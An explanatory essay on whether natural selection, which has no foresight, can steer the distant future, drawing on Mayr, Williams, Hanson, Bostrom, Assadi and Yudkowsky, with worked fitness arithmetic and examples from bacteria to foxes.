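# Can selection without foresight control the distant future?

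## What it would mean for selection to control the future

Natural selection is the process by which some heritable traits become more common in a population and others rarer, because their bearers leave different numbers of offspring. Charles Darwin proposed it in the nineteenth century to explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings. Later writers applied the idea to customs, technologies and firms, which also spread by copying. Whatever is copied most makes up more of the next generation, so selection clearly affects the future. It is much less clear that selection can steer the future toward one distant outcome rather than another. The economist Robin Hanson holds that evolution is already a contest to control the future, while a long tradition in biology holds that selection cannot look ahead. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "control" means.

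### Replicators, selection and fitness

A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself, where the copies vary in ways that affect how many further copies they leave. Genes are the standard example, but a cultural practice can qualify too. A way of fermenting cabbage leaves a copy whenever someone learns it from a neighbour, and an easier version may leave more. The variation has to be heritable, meaning that a copy resembles its original more than it resembles a random member of the population. If a plant grows tall only because it stands in good soil, and its seeds grow to ordinary height elsewhere, its success does not make the next generation taller.

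In *The Autonomy of Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr divides natural selection into two steps. Mutation and recombination (the shuffling of parental genes) produce variants, and survival and reproduction sort them. He adds that the sorting is, strictly speaking, elimination, because it removes the worst-adapted individuals and leaves the rest. Selection is the change in a population that results when some heritable variants leave more copies than others.

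Fitness is the expected number of copies that a variant leaves over a stated period. If the period is one generation, the arithmetic of selection fits on a line:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

The mean is taken over the whole population, weighted by each variant's share. If a variant makes up 10% of a population and each member leaves two copies while all the others leave one, mean fitness is 1.1 and the variant's share rises to 0.1 × 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%. Its share reaches 31% and 47% in the next two generations, and exceeds 99% after ten generations in total. The formula uses only the current generation's fitness values, so calculating the shares in generation fifty requires applying it fifty times, with whatever fitness values the intervening generations turn out to have.

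Which variant is fitter can depend on the period over which fitness is measured. Suppose an annual plant comes in two variants and there is a drought every tenth year. The fast variant leaves 2 offspring in an ordinary year and an average of 0.05 in a drought, while the hardy variant leaves 1.5 every year. The fast variant is fitter over one ordinary year. Over ten years, though, a fast plant leaves about 26 descendants and a hardy plant about 58, and over a thousand years the hardy plant leaves more than 10^35 times as many.

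The one-step rule reaches the same result, but with larger swings along the way. If the two variants start level, the fast one climbs to 93% in nine good years and drops to 31% in the drought. After ten droughts it is down to about three plants in ten thousand. But the rule reaches the long-run result here only because the droughts keep coming and some hardy plants survived until the first one. In a field of twenty plants, the hardy variant's 7% share would be one or two plants, and a little bad luck in the ninth year would have eliminated it permanently.

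Philosophers of biology have tried to define a fitness that covers the whole future. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey define it as a single number, *F*. They take every population that might descend from an organism, in every environment those descendants might meet, weight each by its probability, and let time run to infinity. In *Evolvability*, Bourrat, Deaven and Villegas (2024) split *F* into four parts. Adaptedness is success with the ancestor's traits in the ancestor's environment, and robustness is success with the same traits in a new environment. The other two are forms of evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation, one for the ancestor's environment and one for a new environment.

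Their cases show how much these parts can differ. In one, two bears have long fur that suits a cold climate equally well. The first bear's genetic make-up would let its descendants evolve short fur without harm, but any such change in the second bear's line would bring a serious defect. If the climate warms, the first bear's line is much more likely to last. The bears are invented, and so is much of a second case, in which the ancestors of the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile, may have outlasted a close relative because they were generalists. Sexual reproduction is a real and much-studied example. It has an immediate disadvantage, because parents put resources into males and because meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, breaks up combinations of genes that had worked. Bourrat and colleagues present its long-run benefit as a greater capacity to respond to changing conditions.

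*F* is useful for bookkeeping but easy to mistake for a mechanism. While the climate stays cold, the two bears leave the same number of cubs, so selection cannot favour either. A lineage can therefore have a high *F* by luck, because of how it happens to be built. Saying that selection "maximises long-run fitness" either restates which lineages happened to survive or requires a process that the one-step rule alone does not provide.

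### Three things people call control

Something has **lasting influence**, the loosest of these terms, if the later world would have been different without it. **Control** means bringing about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. **Foresight** is present behaviour that depends on a prediction of later consequences. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) points out that a future state cannot cause an earlier one. When people describe foresight as acting because of something that has not happened yet, the cause has to be something already present, such as an intention or a stored expectation.

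Four very different things can be put through these tests.

| | Lasting influence | Control | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Usually trivial, occasionally enormous | Minimal | None |
| Thermostat | Little | Yes, over the temperature of a room | None |
| Spreading clone | Often large | Over its own abundance, while conditions hold | None in the spreading |
| Chess player | Usually little | Yes, over the result of the game | Yes |

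A stone can have an enormous influence on the future. Mayr's lecture cites the impact of an asteroid near the Yucatán peninsula as the generally accepted explanation for the extinction of the dinosaurs. Few objects have had more influence on the later history of life, but nobody would say that the asteroid controlled it. In a 1997 interview in *Changing ideologies*, Mayr used the word "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end point purely through physical law, like a stone dropping to the floor or hot iron cooling to room temperature.

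Still, the stone is an awkward case for any definition of control. The philosopher Ernest Nagel identified two marks of goal-directed systems, plasticity (reaching the goal by different paths and from different starting points) and persistence (keeping to the goal despite disturbance). A marble in a bowl seems to have both. Nagel added a further condition to exclude it, but Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that no version of this approach has managed to rule out the marble, pick out a unique goal and also make sense of goals that are never reached. It seems better to treat control as a matter of degree and count the marble as having very little. It reaches the bottom of the bowl from anywhere on the side, but a matchstick in its path can stop it because it can't go around.

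A thermostat does rather better because it corrects its errors. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) analysed this behaviour as negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal drives the next action. They also divided feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, with no sign that it extrapolates the source's path. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. An ordinary thermostat is non-predictive, like the amoeba, since it switches on the heating when the room is already cold.

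The spreading clone could be a waterweed that grows from broken fragments and fills a lake. It fills the lake wherever the first fragment lands, and it grows back if half of it is cleared, so it controls its own abundance under present conditions. But if the full lake runs short of nutrients in autumn, the weed may die back, and nothing in its spring growth depended on an estimate of autumn conditions. Its influence on the lake may still last for centuries, and this combination of lasting influence and no foresight is the one most likely to mislead. *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (Mayr, 1983) quotes a fossil example from Stephen Jay Gould and Bradford Calloway, in which shellfish that kept their byssus (the threads that anchor them) into adulthood may have gained only a local advantage, while making much later diversity possible. Mayr concludes that an adaptation is defined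 by what has already happened, not by its potential for the future.

A chess player shows the reverse pattern. A strong player can force a win from many positions against an opponent trying their hardest to prevent it, and will sacrifice a queen to deliver mate four moves later, but the game usually has little lasting effect on the world.

### The process and its products

Selection is a process that happens to populations. Its products include organisms and, if it also acts on cultural practices, some institutions. A claim about the process does not carry over to its products, or vice versa. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, argued that an individual with a programme can act purposefully but a historical process cannot. His example was a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The immediate causes were the shortening days, which had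 made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that arrived that day. The evolutionary cause was that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so over thousands of generations selection had built the response to day length into the species.

Mayr described the warbler's purposefulness as *teleonomic*, a word the biologist Colin Pittendrigh had introduced a few years earlier. Teleology, in the sense Mayr rejected, holds that evolution itself tends towards a plan or a final perfection. Teleonomy covers only the apparent purposefulness of systems that run on a stored programme. Because the programme exists before the behaviour, no cause has to run backwards in time. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, made the compatible point that selection, a mechanistic process, accounts for structures and behaviour that do have ends.

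Mayr's notion of a programme has held up less well than the distinction he used it to draw. Okasha regards the genetic programme as a metaphor at best, since which genes are active often depends on environmental triggers. He thinks an inner representation of the goal is a more promising candidate for what goal-directed systems have in common, though he doubts that it covers every case. He leaves open the possibility that such systems share nothing except how they appear to human observers. These doubts about what goal-directed systems share don't imply that the evolutionary process is purposeful.

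McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, takes a dissenting view of the process itself. He puts evolution in the same class as thermostats, torpedoes and food-seeking organisms because all of them return to a path after errors and find it from different starting points. Much of the apparent conflict with Mayr goes away once we distinguish control from foresight, since McShea's two criteria are for control, while Mayr was denying purpose and plan.

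Some cases fit McShea's description. Rails from Madagascar settled the atoll of Aldabra and lost the power of flight, probably because there were few or no predators to flee. The sea then covered the atoll and wiped out the flightless birds. When the land re-emerged, the same species came back and became flightless again. But two cases starting from much the same ancestor are weak evidence of control from *many* starting points. Each step toward flightlessness was also beneficial at the time, so this example is little evidence about outcomes whose benefits come only much later.

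Selection has no foresight, but its products can act ahead of events. Warblers leave before the food runs out. In Mayr's example from the interview, lions split into two groups to surround their prey. Mayr took this as evidence of planning, though he had once thought such purposive behaviour strictly human. Firms and governments write plans that run for decades. None of this shows that selection has planned anything, or that the planners' aims match what selection would have brought about. Selection produced human brains, and many people use them to plan to have fewer children than they could. If a government one day steers the distant future, how much of that control can be attributed to selection will depend on whether selection also shaped the government's aims and keeps them in place.

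### Forecasting a storm and preventing one

A barometer's needle drops before a storm. Someone who has recorded enough barometer readings and weather has a predictive model, which is stored information that can be used to estimate what comes next. Pushing the needle back up would not prevent the storm. Low air pressure moves the needle and is also part of the weather system that brings the storm, so the two go together although neither causes the other. A causal model is a predictive model that also correctly predicts what would happen if someone deliberately changed something.

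The warbler responds to short days, which reliably precede a hungry winter but don't cause it. If someone lengthened the bird's evenings with lamps, its response would mislead it, because the frost would still come on schedule. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day with the light, and suggests that they probably benefit from something that accompanies the light level, such as escape from predators, rather than from the light level itself. In both cases selection has tied behaviour to a cue, which works well as long as the cue and the consequence keep occurring together. Whether this already counts as foresight is disputed. The behaviour depends on something that predicts a consequence, but the animal need not represent that consequence.

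Behaviour that looks planned may have a very simple source. Spiders of the genus *Portia* make long detours to reach prey they can no longer see, after seeming to survey the route carefully. Experiments that Okasha describes showed that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two stricter tests for goals. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food must stop pressing once the experimenter has made that food unattractive; otherwise the pressing is only habit. And if the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, the rat must be able to learn the change. Okasha objects that the second test is too demanding, since an animal can act on beliefs and desires without being able to work out "if I did this, I would get that". He may well be right about goals, but this ability is what a causal model adds,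 and the chess player uses it for every candidate move.

Can selection produce control and foresight over long periods, either directly or through the organisms and institutions it leaves behind? And does control or foresight require a causal model, as some theorems about regulators and agents may suggest, or is it enough to have cues that have always worked before?

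## The view that evolution is a contest to control the future

In 2018, Robin Hanson wrote a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, about how to influence the distant future in a world where hardly anyone else is trying to. He took this to be the usual assumption among effective altruists, people who try to reason carefully about how to do the most good. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, which soon followed, argues that it would be puzzling if this assumption were right. The present world came out of billions of years of competition, and the competitors that lasted were good at making later ones resemble them. These competitors included organisms and species in biology, and nations, languages, religions, cities, firms and families in culture. An empire that conquers a neighbouring region, for example, makes the people there more like its own, so empires that conquer well have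 more lasting influence.

Anyone who hopes to shape the far future therefore has rivals, and most competitors lose. Hanson advises finding out who has been winning lately and why, and probably joining an existing alliance instead of working alone. He also thinks people stay motivated more easily in a fight than in a general effort to help the world.

In his next post, *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson described history so far as a fierce competition among organisms, genes, cultures and other units "to control the distant future". He conceded that almost all the behaviour it has produced concerns the short term. Predators and prey evolved brains that could plan briefly during a chase or a fight. Human foragers didn't plan much further ahead, and it took a lot of cultural selection to get farmers to plan for a year, saving grain to eat in winter and sow in spring. Organisations now manage modest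 plans of a few years but fail badly at much longer or larger ones. He saw a similar pattern in the machine learning systems of 2018, which mostly reacted to the current situation even when their makers had selected them for how a game ended.

The concession is compatible with the claim, because a variant can come to dominate the distant future by doing slightly better in every generation, even if none of its bearers plans beyond the current season. But if billions of years of competition have mostly produced organisms that plan minutes ahead, then either long-term planning has rarely helped or it is very hard to evolve. Hanson thinks it is hard to evolve.

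### Why so few competitors plan far ahead

Hanson did not assume that existing groups neglect the future. Governments often reject policies that advocates say would help in the long run, such as measures against global warming, but others dispute the value of those policies. A group may also care about the long run but fail to coordinate.

The strongest evidence Hanson found was financial. Returns on investment have long stayed well above the rate of economic growth, so a patient group could buy future influence cheaply. If a fund earns 5% a year and reinvests all of it while the world economy grows at 3%, the fund grows about 47-fold relative to the economy in 200 years. Individuals die and cannot control what their heirs do with the money, but these problems should be smaller for a religion or a nation. Hanson asked why such groups don't save more.

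As further evidence, he noted that about 8% of world output goes to projects costing over a billion dollars each, and that these tend to run late, exceed their budgets and cost more than they are worth. Religions and ideologies are exceptions to the general neglect of the future, since they put a great deal of effort into converting outsiders and teaching the young, for gains that come much later. Farming societies arguably also acted for the long term when they promoted fertility and war.

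One of three explanations Hanson considered for this pattern is that genes still set human time preferences. On one evolutionary theory, parents should value a benefit to their child about half as much as a benefit to themselves, because the child shares only half of each parent's genes. Hanson thought the resulting discount rate, a halving of value each generation, was fairly close to actual rates of return. Cultures may evolve faster than genes, but on this account they have not overcome inherited impatience. A reader objected that ageing explains most of the discounting.

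Another explanation is that humans plan badly. People are good at improving what they do by trial and error, but their abstract reasoning about the long run is unreliable. They are overconfident, they like to show off, and those who manage other people's resources may steal them. Groups that trusted their members with large reserves and long plans would have suffered. Gains from religious conversion, fertility, prestige and war are harder to steal or waste on a bad plan.

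Hanson leaned towards a third explanation, that cultures learn slowly and have not yet found a general way to make long-term plans, or to trust organised groups to carry them out and hold the assets. They have tried many narrower methods, and a few have worked, so they act with the long term in mind in some areas and follow inherited impatience elsewhere.

He called this a compromise, and it is hard to test against the other two views because it borrows from both. Missionary religion counts against strict genetic control, since celibate clergy spread a faith instead of having children. It helps much less in choosing between bad planning and slow learning, because under either we would expect long-term effort mainly where individual planners can do little damage. The choice matters because if human planning is incurably bad, short-term thinking may last as long as humans are in charge, whereas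 slow learners may eventually come to plan further ahead.

Hanson argued in *Long Views Are Coming* that competition, if it continues for long enough, will select for units that take longer and longer views, until some of them care about the distant future and can plan for it effectively. He expects these units to have enough of an advantage to dominate. He named the date on which this happens "Long View Day" and called for hastening it, because he thinks neglect of the long run, including the risk of extinction, is arguably the biggest thing wrong with the world today. Each nation, firm or family would benefit from learning to plan better, so progress does not require them all to agree.

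He saw poor accountability as a key obstacle. A failed five-year plan can wreck a career, but someone can build a comfortable career on a fifty-year plan that will fail later. He suggested experiments with long-term prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes. If those were not enough, he would consider releasing some organisations from tight human control and letting selection favour those with better long-term views. He admitted having reservations about powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living humans, but he feared that ruling them out might mean permanently neglecting the future. *Abstract Views Are Coming* repeated the forecast two years later. The forecast assumes that patience is an advantage under competition, which is itself a large economic claim.

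### Whose goal is it?

Selection for leaving similar descendants doesn't require an aim, although the phrase "competing to control" suggests one. For example, a waterweed can fill a lake with its descendants without aiming to.

Humans are more likely to have such an aim, but they mostly lack it too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks. Few men do this, because few people have any great desire for reproductive success in the abstract. People want sex, and many want to bring up children. These desires led to more descendants before contraception than they do now.

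Bostrom expects that human preferences would adapt if technology and society stopped changing. People might evolve a direct desire for reproductive success or a strong aversion to birth control. Culture could have the same effect sooner. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes all birth control and regards high fertility as a blessing, and whose women have nine children on average. Only people with the direct desire for reproductive success would be trying to leave descendants for its own sake, though the others would leave just as many while pursuing something else.

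Hanson measures success by resemblance, which is an even rarer aim. A conqueror may want tribute and secure borders but care little which language his subjects' grandchildren speak. Missionaries are an exception, since they want later generations to share their beliefs.

It is also unclear how closely a competitor's descendants must resemble it for it to win. Latin's descendants, including Spanish, Portuguese and French, have hundreds of millions of speakers, but very few of them could follow a speech by Cicero. Latin is among the most successful languages in history if we count its descendants, but much less successful if we count the people who still speak it. Over one generation the two measures give nearly the same result, because a copy is very similar to its original. Over a hundred generations small changes add up, and a contest to leave descendants may have a different winner from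 a contest to make the distant future resemble the competitor.

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, a later post that seems to date from the Covid-19 pandemic or after, Hanson wrote that evolving genes and cultures are overwhelmingly occupied with accommodating their competitors and "have nothing else they want". Genes don't literally want anything, but this is reasonable shorthand for selection. However, it only supports a claim about lasting influence. To control the future, a competitor would have to bring about its outcome despite its rivals, and most competitors have failed to do so. The survival of some doesn't show that they controlled the result, just as a knockout tournament produces a champion even if the players settle every match by tossing a coin.

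Hanson's forecast is about units that actually care about the distant future and plan for it. For it to come true, competition would have to turn things that merely behave as if they wanted descendants into things that want a particular future. Competition could do this, but an aversion to birth control would also raise the number of descendants, without any planning. Selection would favor planning over such an aversion only if planning left more copies along the way.

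### A future that nobody chose

Competition can determine what the future is like without any of the competitors controlling it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The resulting world must differ significantly and persistently from the one the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand if they could. An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied does not count, because the parties might have reached it by bargaining, and neither does competition that someone set up on purpose, such as an election.

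Assadi's historical example is the spread of agriculture. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. When growing populations led farmers and foragers to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Jared Diamond called the transition "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, since no one chose it. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the globe.

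Assadi presents this as a plausible reading of the evidence rather than settled history. Some foragers may have taken up farming because they preferred it, in which case conquest played a smaller role. But even they would have been choosing how to feed themselves, without trying to create a world of farmers. Like the waterweed, farming spread without foresight and had a lasting influence.

Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, made the same point on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody decided that farming should displace foraging, or chose the complex states, widespread slavery and stricter social hierarchies that followed. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competitive pressures are strong or random drift is substantial. He therefore finds ambiguity in the common worry that humanity will lose control of its future because of artificial intelligence,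 since in a fairly strong sense humanity never had control.

Garfinkel acknowledges that a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence. A reader pointed out that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where climate and crops are more similar to India's. Garfinkel accepted that such cultural differences can persist and matter a great deal, but he thinks technological and economic change explains more over long periods. He guesses that without such change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC, though this would be hard to measure.

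Assadi himself gives counterexamples. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Some constitutions and religions have preserved a few people's decisions for centuries. He suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary, partly because incomes are now far above subsistence. Technology has also been changing too fast for the institutions best suited to one stage to take over before the next begins. If technological progress slows or stops, selection may have time to make the best-suited institutions dominant.

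### What it would take to steer

Bostrom asks how anyone could prevent an evolutionary outcome they could foresee. He imagines digital copies of human minds that hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because this is cheaper, until nothing conscious remains. In another scenario, the fittest way of life is endless repetitive work. He claims that we have no good grounds for trusting evolution to avoid these outcomes, though he does not predict either.

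People could try to prevent the dangerous variants. Bostrom thinks that advanced technology could almost eliminate copying errors, but that new types would still come from learning, growth and new combinations of existing parts. Some people alive today would also give up leisure and copy themselves many times if that made them more successful, and the fitter type would start with them.

The alternative is to change which types are fit. Laws, taxes and subsidies already affect who prospers, so a society could tax the most ruthlessly efficient ways of life and subsidise the ones it values. But even if a government restrains selection within its borders, selection continues between countries. A country that protects art and leisure at the expense of output will fall behind one that does not. Eventually it will have to drop the policy or become marginal, and if it foresees this, it may drop the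 policy early.

Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution over the long term. A singleton is a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. It would need to have no outside competitors and prevent internal developments from overthrowing it. Bostrom adds that creating one might raise the risk of permanent global oppression, and leaves open whether people should work towards one now.

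The argument is persuasive if two assumptions hold: that protecting what people value makes a society less competitive, and that more competitive societies can use their lead to gain at other societies' expense. Assadi questions the second assumption. He thinks a world government could stop competition from determining the future, but that strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defence over attack could in principle do so too. As an example of coordination, he cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves, without an outside authority. If defence had a strong advantage, a community could ignore richer neighbours because they could not conquer it.

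Some of this disagreement is about words, since Bostrom's singleton can be an alliance. But the disagreement about defence is real, because Bostrom would regard it as a disaster if a protected community survived indefinitely but held an ever smaller share of the world's resources while its competitors took the rest.

Assadi uses his conditions to set a minimum probability. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all of them are absent, its probability is at least the probability that they are all absent. Someone who gave each condition an even chance, assuming that the others had failed, would have to put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. This is a minimum because a world government makes it possible to choose the future but doesn't guarantee that anyone will, and the government may not last. Even a million years would be a tiny part of the time for which the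 Earth can still support life.

Ending competition would remove an obstacle to controlling the future, but whoever was in charge would still have to know which actions lead to which outcomes. Assadi notes that choosing the future takes a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences, and he sets aside whether people can acquire it. Bostrom's singleton would need some of the same knowledge to recognise which developments threatened it.

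### Competition as a constraint

Hanson thinks most people who claim to take a long view have their priorities wrong. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he complained that they debate what they want and assume that someone can overrule competition. He suspects they talk about the long term mainly to signal their values to associates.

He argues that constraints matter more as the time horizon gets longer. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours must avoid falling off a cliff but can skip work, go without food and betray their friends. Someone who cares about the next decade can't do any of these for long. A nation trying to get through a two-year pandemic can borrow heavily and neglect its schools. If it wants to prosper for a century, it has to attend to its debt, fertility and the quality of its institutions, and to how these compare with its rivals'.

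The arithmetic of selection supports him when a disadvantage persists. If one of two equally common variants leaves 1% fewer copies in every generation, it still makes up about 47% of the population after ten generations, but only about 0.004% after a thousand. But disadvantages do not always persist. The hardy annual plant declined only until the next drought, and a costly institution may save a country in a crisis that its rivals did not prepare for. A long-term planner therefore has to know which disadvantages will last.

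Hanson's reply is compatible with much of what Bostrom says. Both hold that a local power that ignores competition will lose to those that don't. They differ over whether long-term planners should try to end the competition or win it. Hanson's examples leave out that, if competition is severe enough, a planner has to do whatever it takes to win, and so may have excellent foresight but no influence over the future. A reader of Hanson's post concluded that people who don't know how strong competition will be should concentrate on the possible worlds in which it is weak, because very strong competition will lead to much the same equilibrium whatever anyone does now. This advice is less convincing if strong competition could lead to several quite different equilibria, because early choices might then decide which one the world ends up in.

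## The view that selection cannot look ahead

Hanson concedes that competition has mostly produced short-term behaviour, as the evolutionary biologist George Williams would have expected. In his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, Williams attacked the then-common habit among biologists of explaining traits by their benefit to the species. In an essay on the book, *Foxes in the Snow*, Richard Dawkins lists some of the claims at issue: animals die of old age to make room for the young, individuals breed less to avoid overpopulation, and predators take care not to run out of prey. If such claims were true, selection would regularly make animals give something up now for their group's future.

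In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the book's closing chapter, Williams held that selection favours a gene only for how good it is on average at producing individuals that pass on copies of it. The gene competes with the other variants in the population at the time. It can therefore spread while the population heads for disaster, as long as its bearers do slightly better than their neighbours. Williams concluded that species have no mechanisms that serve their own survival. He asked whether a species has anything like a Five-Year Plan or a collective will to avoid extinction. No modern biologist had explicitly said so, but he suspected that some distinguished ones unconsciously thought of species as nations. In a later essay, Williams called selection "a process for maximizing short-sighted selfishness".

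Dawkins made the same point in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) by contrasting selection with a real watchmaker, who plans how the cogs and springs will fit together for a purpose he has in mind. Dawkins wrote that selection "has no vision, no foresight, no sight at all".

Calling selection "short-sighted" needs some qualification, because fitness over one generation covers everything that happens in a lifetime. Selection can easily favour a squirrel that buries nuts in October and eats them in January. It cannot favour a benefit that makes no difference to reproduction. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained Williams's view to lay readers in a series of blog posts in 2007. One of them, *An Alien God*, gives the example of old elephants, which starve once their last set of teeth falls out. They have finished breeding by then, so a gene that gave them a painless death would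 leave no more copies than one that didn't.

### A rescue that comes too late

Suppose that 10% of the plants in a population have a trait that makes them release a substance but gives them 1% fewer offspring in every generation. In generation 200, a fungus will arrive. If at least 5% of the plants have the trait then, the substance will stop the fungus and save the whole population, including the plants that don't produce it. Otherwise, the fungus will kill every plant.

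It is easiest to follow the odds, meaning the number of plants with the trait for each plant without it. They start at 1 to 9, and each generation multiplies them by 0.99:

odds in generation *t* = (1/9) × 0.99^*t*

After 200 generations the multiplier is about 0.13 and the trait's share is about 1.5%. The share fell below the necessary 5% around generation 75, so the fungus kills everything. The formula includes nothing about the fungus, so the trait would have declined at the same rate if the fungus had been harmless or had never been coming.

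A gardener who knew the date could save the population with little effort. She could let the trait become rare, keep a few plants that have it in pots, and sow their seeds everywhere shortly before generation 200. What she did in the first 199 generations would depend on a prediction about the 200th.

The result would be different if the trait protected only the plants that carry it. The fungus would then kill all the others and raise the trait's share from 1.5% to 100% in one generation, much as a drought rescued the hardy annual plant described earlier. A benefit that goes only to carriers has its full effect on selection whenever it arrives, provided some carriers are left. A population of 100,000 would have about 1,500 carriers, but in a population of fifty the expected number is less than one.

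A benefit shared by all the plants does not make the trait more common, even when it arrives. If having the trait in 1% of the plants had been enough to stop the fungus, all the plants would have survived and the trait would have kept declining. In *Evolving to Extinction*, Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" whose bearers sacrifice themselves to save their species. The gene becomes rarer each time it saves the species. If such threats keep coming, the gene disappears and the species goes extinct soon afterwards.

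### Parts that would be useful later

The same limit applies to how selection builds things. An engineer can fit a bracket today because she plans to hang a shelf on it tomorrow, but selection can preserve a part only if it is already useful, or at least does little harm.

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky uses two standard approximations to show how much this matters. If a new mutation gives its bearers an advantage *s*, so that they have 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others, then

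chance of spreading to the whole population ≈ 2*s*

generations needed, if it does spread ≈ 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s*

where *N* is the size of the population. The approximations assume a small advantage and a steady population size. A mutation with a 1% advantage in a population of a million has a 2% chance of spreading everywhere, and needs about 2,763 generations to do it. For humans, at 25 years per generation, that is nearly 70,000 years.

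Now suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. Once everyone has A, the chance is one in ten. Most early mutations to B will therefore disappear, however valuable the combination would have been. In reply to a reader, Yudkowsky accepted that the spread of the two genes could overlap somewhat, with substantial selection for B once half the population had A. But A still has to become common for a reason that doesn't depend on B.

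The human retina shows what can happen when no such series of useful steps is available. Its light-sensitive cells are at the back and its nerves come out of the front, so the nerves pass back through the retina and leave a blind spot. Other animals have evolved eyes with the parts the right way round. Yudkowsky argues that no single mutation could rearrange the whole human retina, and that an animal with a half-finished redesign would be blind, so its genes would disappear long before any of its descendants could benefit from the better eye.

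### The prudent predator

Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* recounts that before 1966, serious biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee, believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. When he accepted the Kistler Prize, Dawkins attacked the related idea that predators hunt with restraint. He argued that a single selfish mutant would quickly outbreed the prudent majority, according to Reason's *Richard Dawkins and the Future*.

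On an island with a hundred foxes, a fox that spares a rabbit gives up a whole meal. If the rabbit leaves ten surviving young and all the foxes hunt them equally, that fox can expect to get a tenth of a rabbit in return, and its rivals get the rest. It loses even if the young appear within a few weeks. Delay makes the loss worse, but the main problem here is that the fox shares the benefit with its rivals.

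Dawkins reportedly concluded that short-term advantage always defeats long-term prudence. "Always" is too strong, because selection could favour restraint if each fox had its own hunting ground and could keep the others out. A fox that spared one rabbit would then get up to ten in return, without understanding why this worked. Dawkins described the human equivalent in the same talk. Farmers who share a pasture each add cows until the grass is gone, but a farmer with a fenced field bears the loss from his own overgrazing.

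Apparent prudence is also weak evidence that an animal evolved to conserve its food supply. A fox may leave some rabbits alive simply because the last few are hard to find. Williams insisted that a beneficial effect is an adaptation only if something about the organism appears designed to produce it. By this test, laying eggs is the function of a turtle's trip up the beach, but suicide is not the function of a lemming's plunge into the sea, even if its death leaves more food for other lemmings.

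Sex ratios provide much broader evidence that individual advantage usually outweighs group advantage. In many species the father contributes nothing after mating, so the population would grow faster if most births were female. Yudkowsky compares a group in which each mother has two sons and two daughters with another in which each has one son and three daughters. The second group has 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren. But it has three females for every male, so each son fathers twelve young on average while each daughter bears four. A mother with four sons would have 48 grandchildren, while her neighbours would have 24 each. Any heritable tendency to have sons would spread until sons were no longer scarce. Selection on individuals therefore favours parents who put equal resources into sons and daughters, and the sexes are roughly balanced in the vast majority of species,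 including those whose males leave straight after mating.

Biologists still disagree about how far this generalises. The Evolution and Medicine Review summarises an anniversary article in which Boomsma defends Williams. According to the summary, selection between groups can sometimes change gene frequencies, but it never produces lasting group adaptations that individual advantage doesn't explain better. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson disagree with Williams about group selection. Another possible reply is that lineages die out more often if their members lack restraint, so selection among lineages might preserve restraint even when selection within them removes it.

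### Evolving to extinction

The one-step rule gives a variant's share of the population but takes no account of the population's size. A variant's share can rise while the population shrinks, even reaching 100% shortly before the population dies out. When selection itself causes the decline, biologists call it evolutionary suicide.

The best-known experiments use *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells cooperate when food runs out. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes how tens of thousands of cells gather into a structure called a fruiting body. A small minority become spores, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Strains that biologists call cheaters produce few spores alone, but more than their share when mixed with cooperative cells.

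Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed several cheater strains with the normal strain and put each mixture through repeated cycles of starvation, spore formation, germination and growth. Some cheaters persisted at high frequency with little effect on the total population, while others persisted only after a severe crash. In other mixtures the cheaters died out and the normal strain survived, and in some the whole population went extinct.

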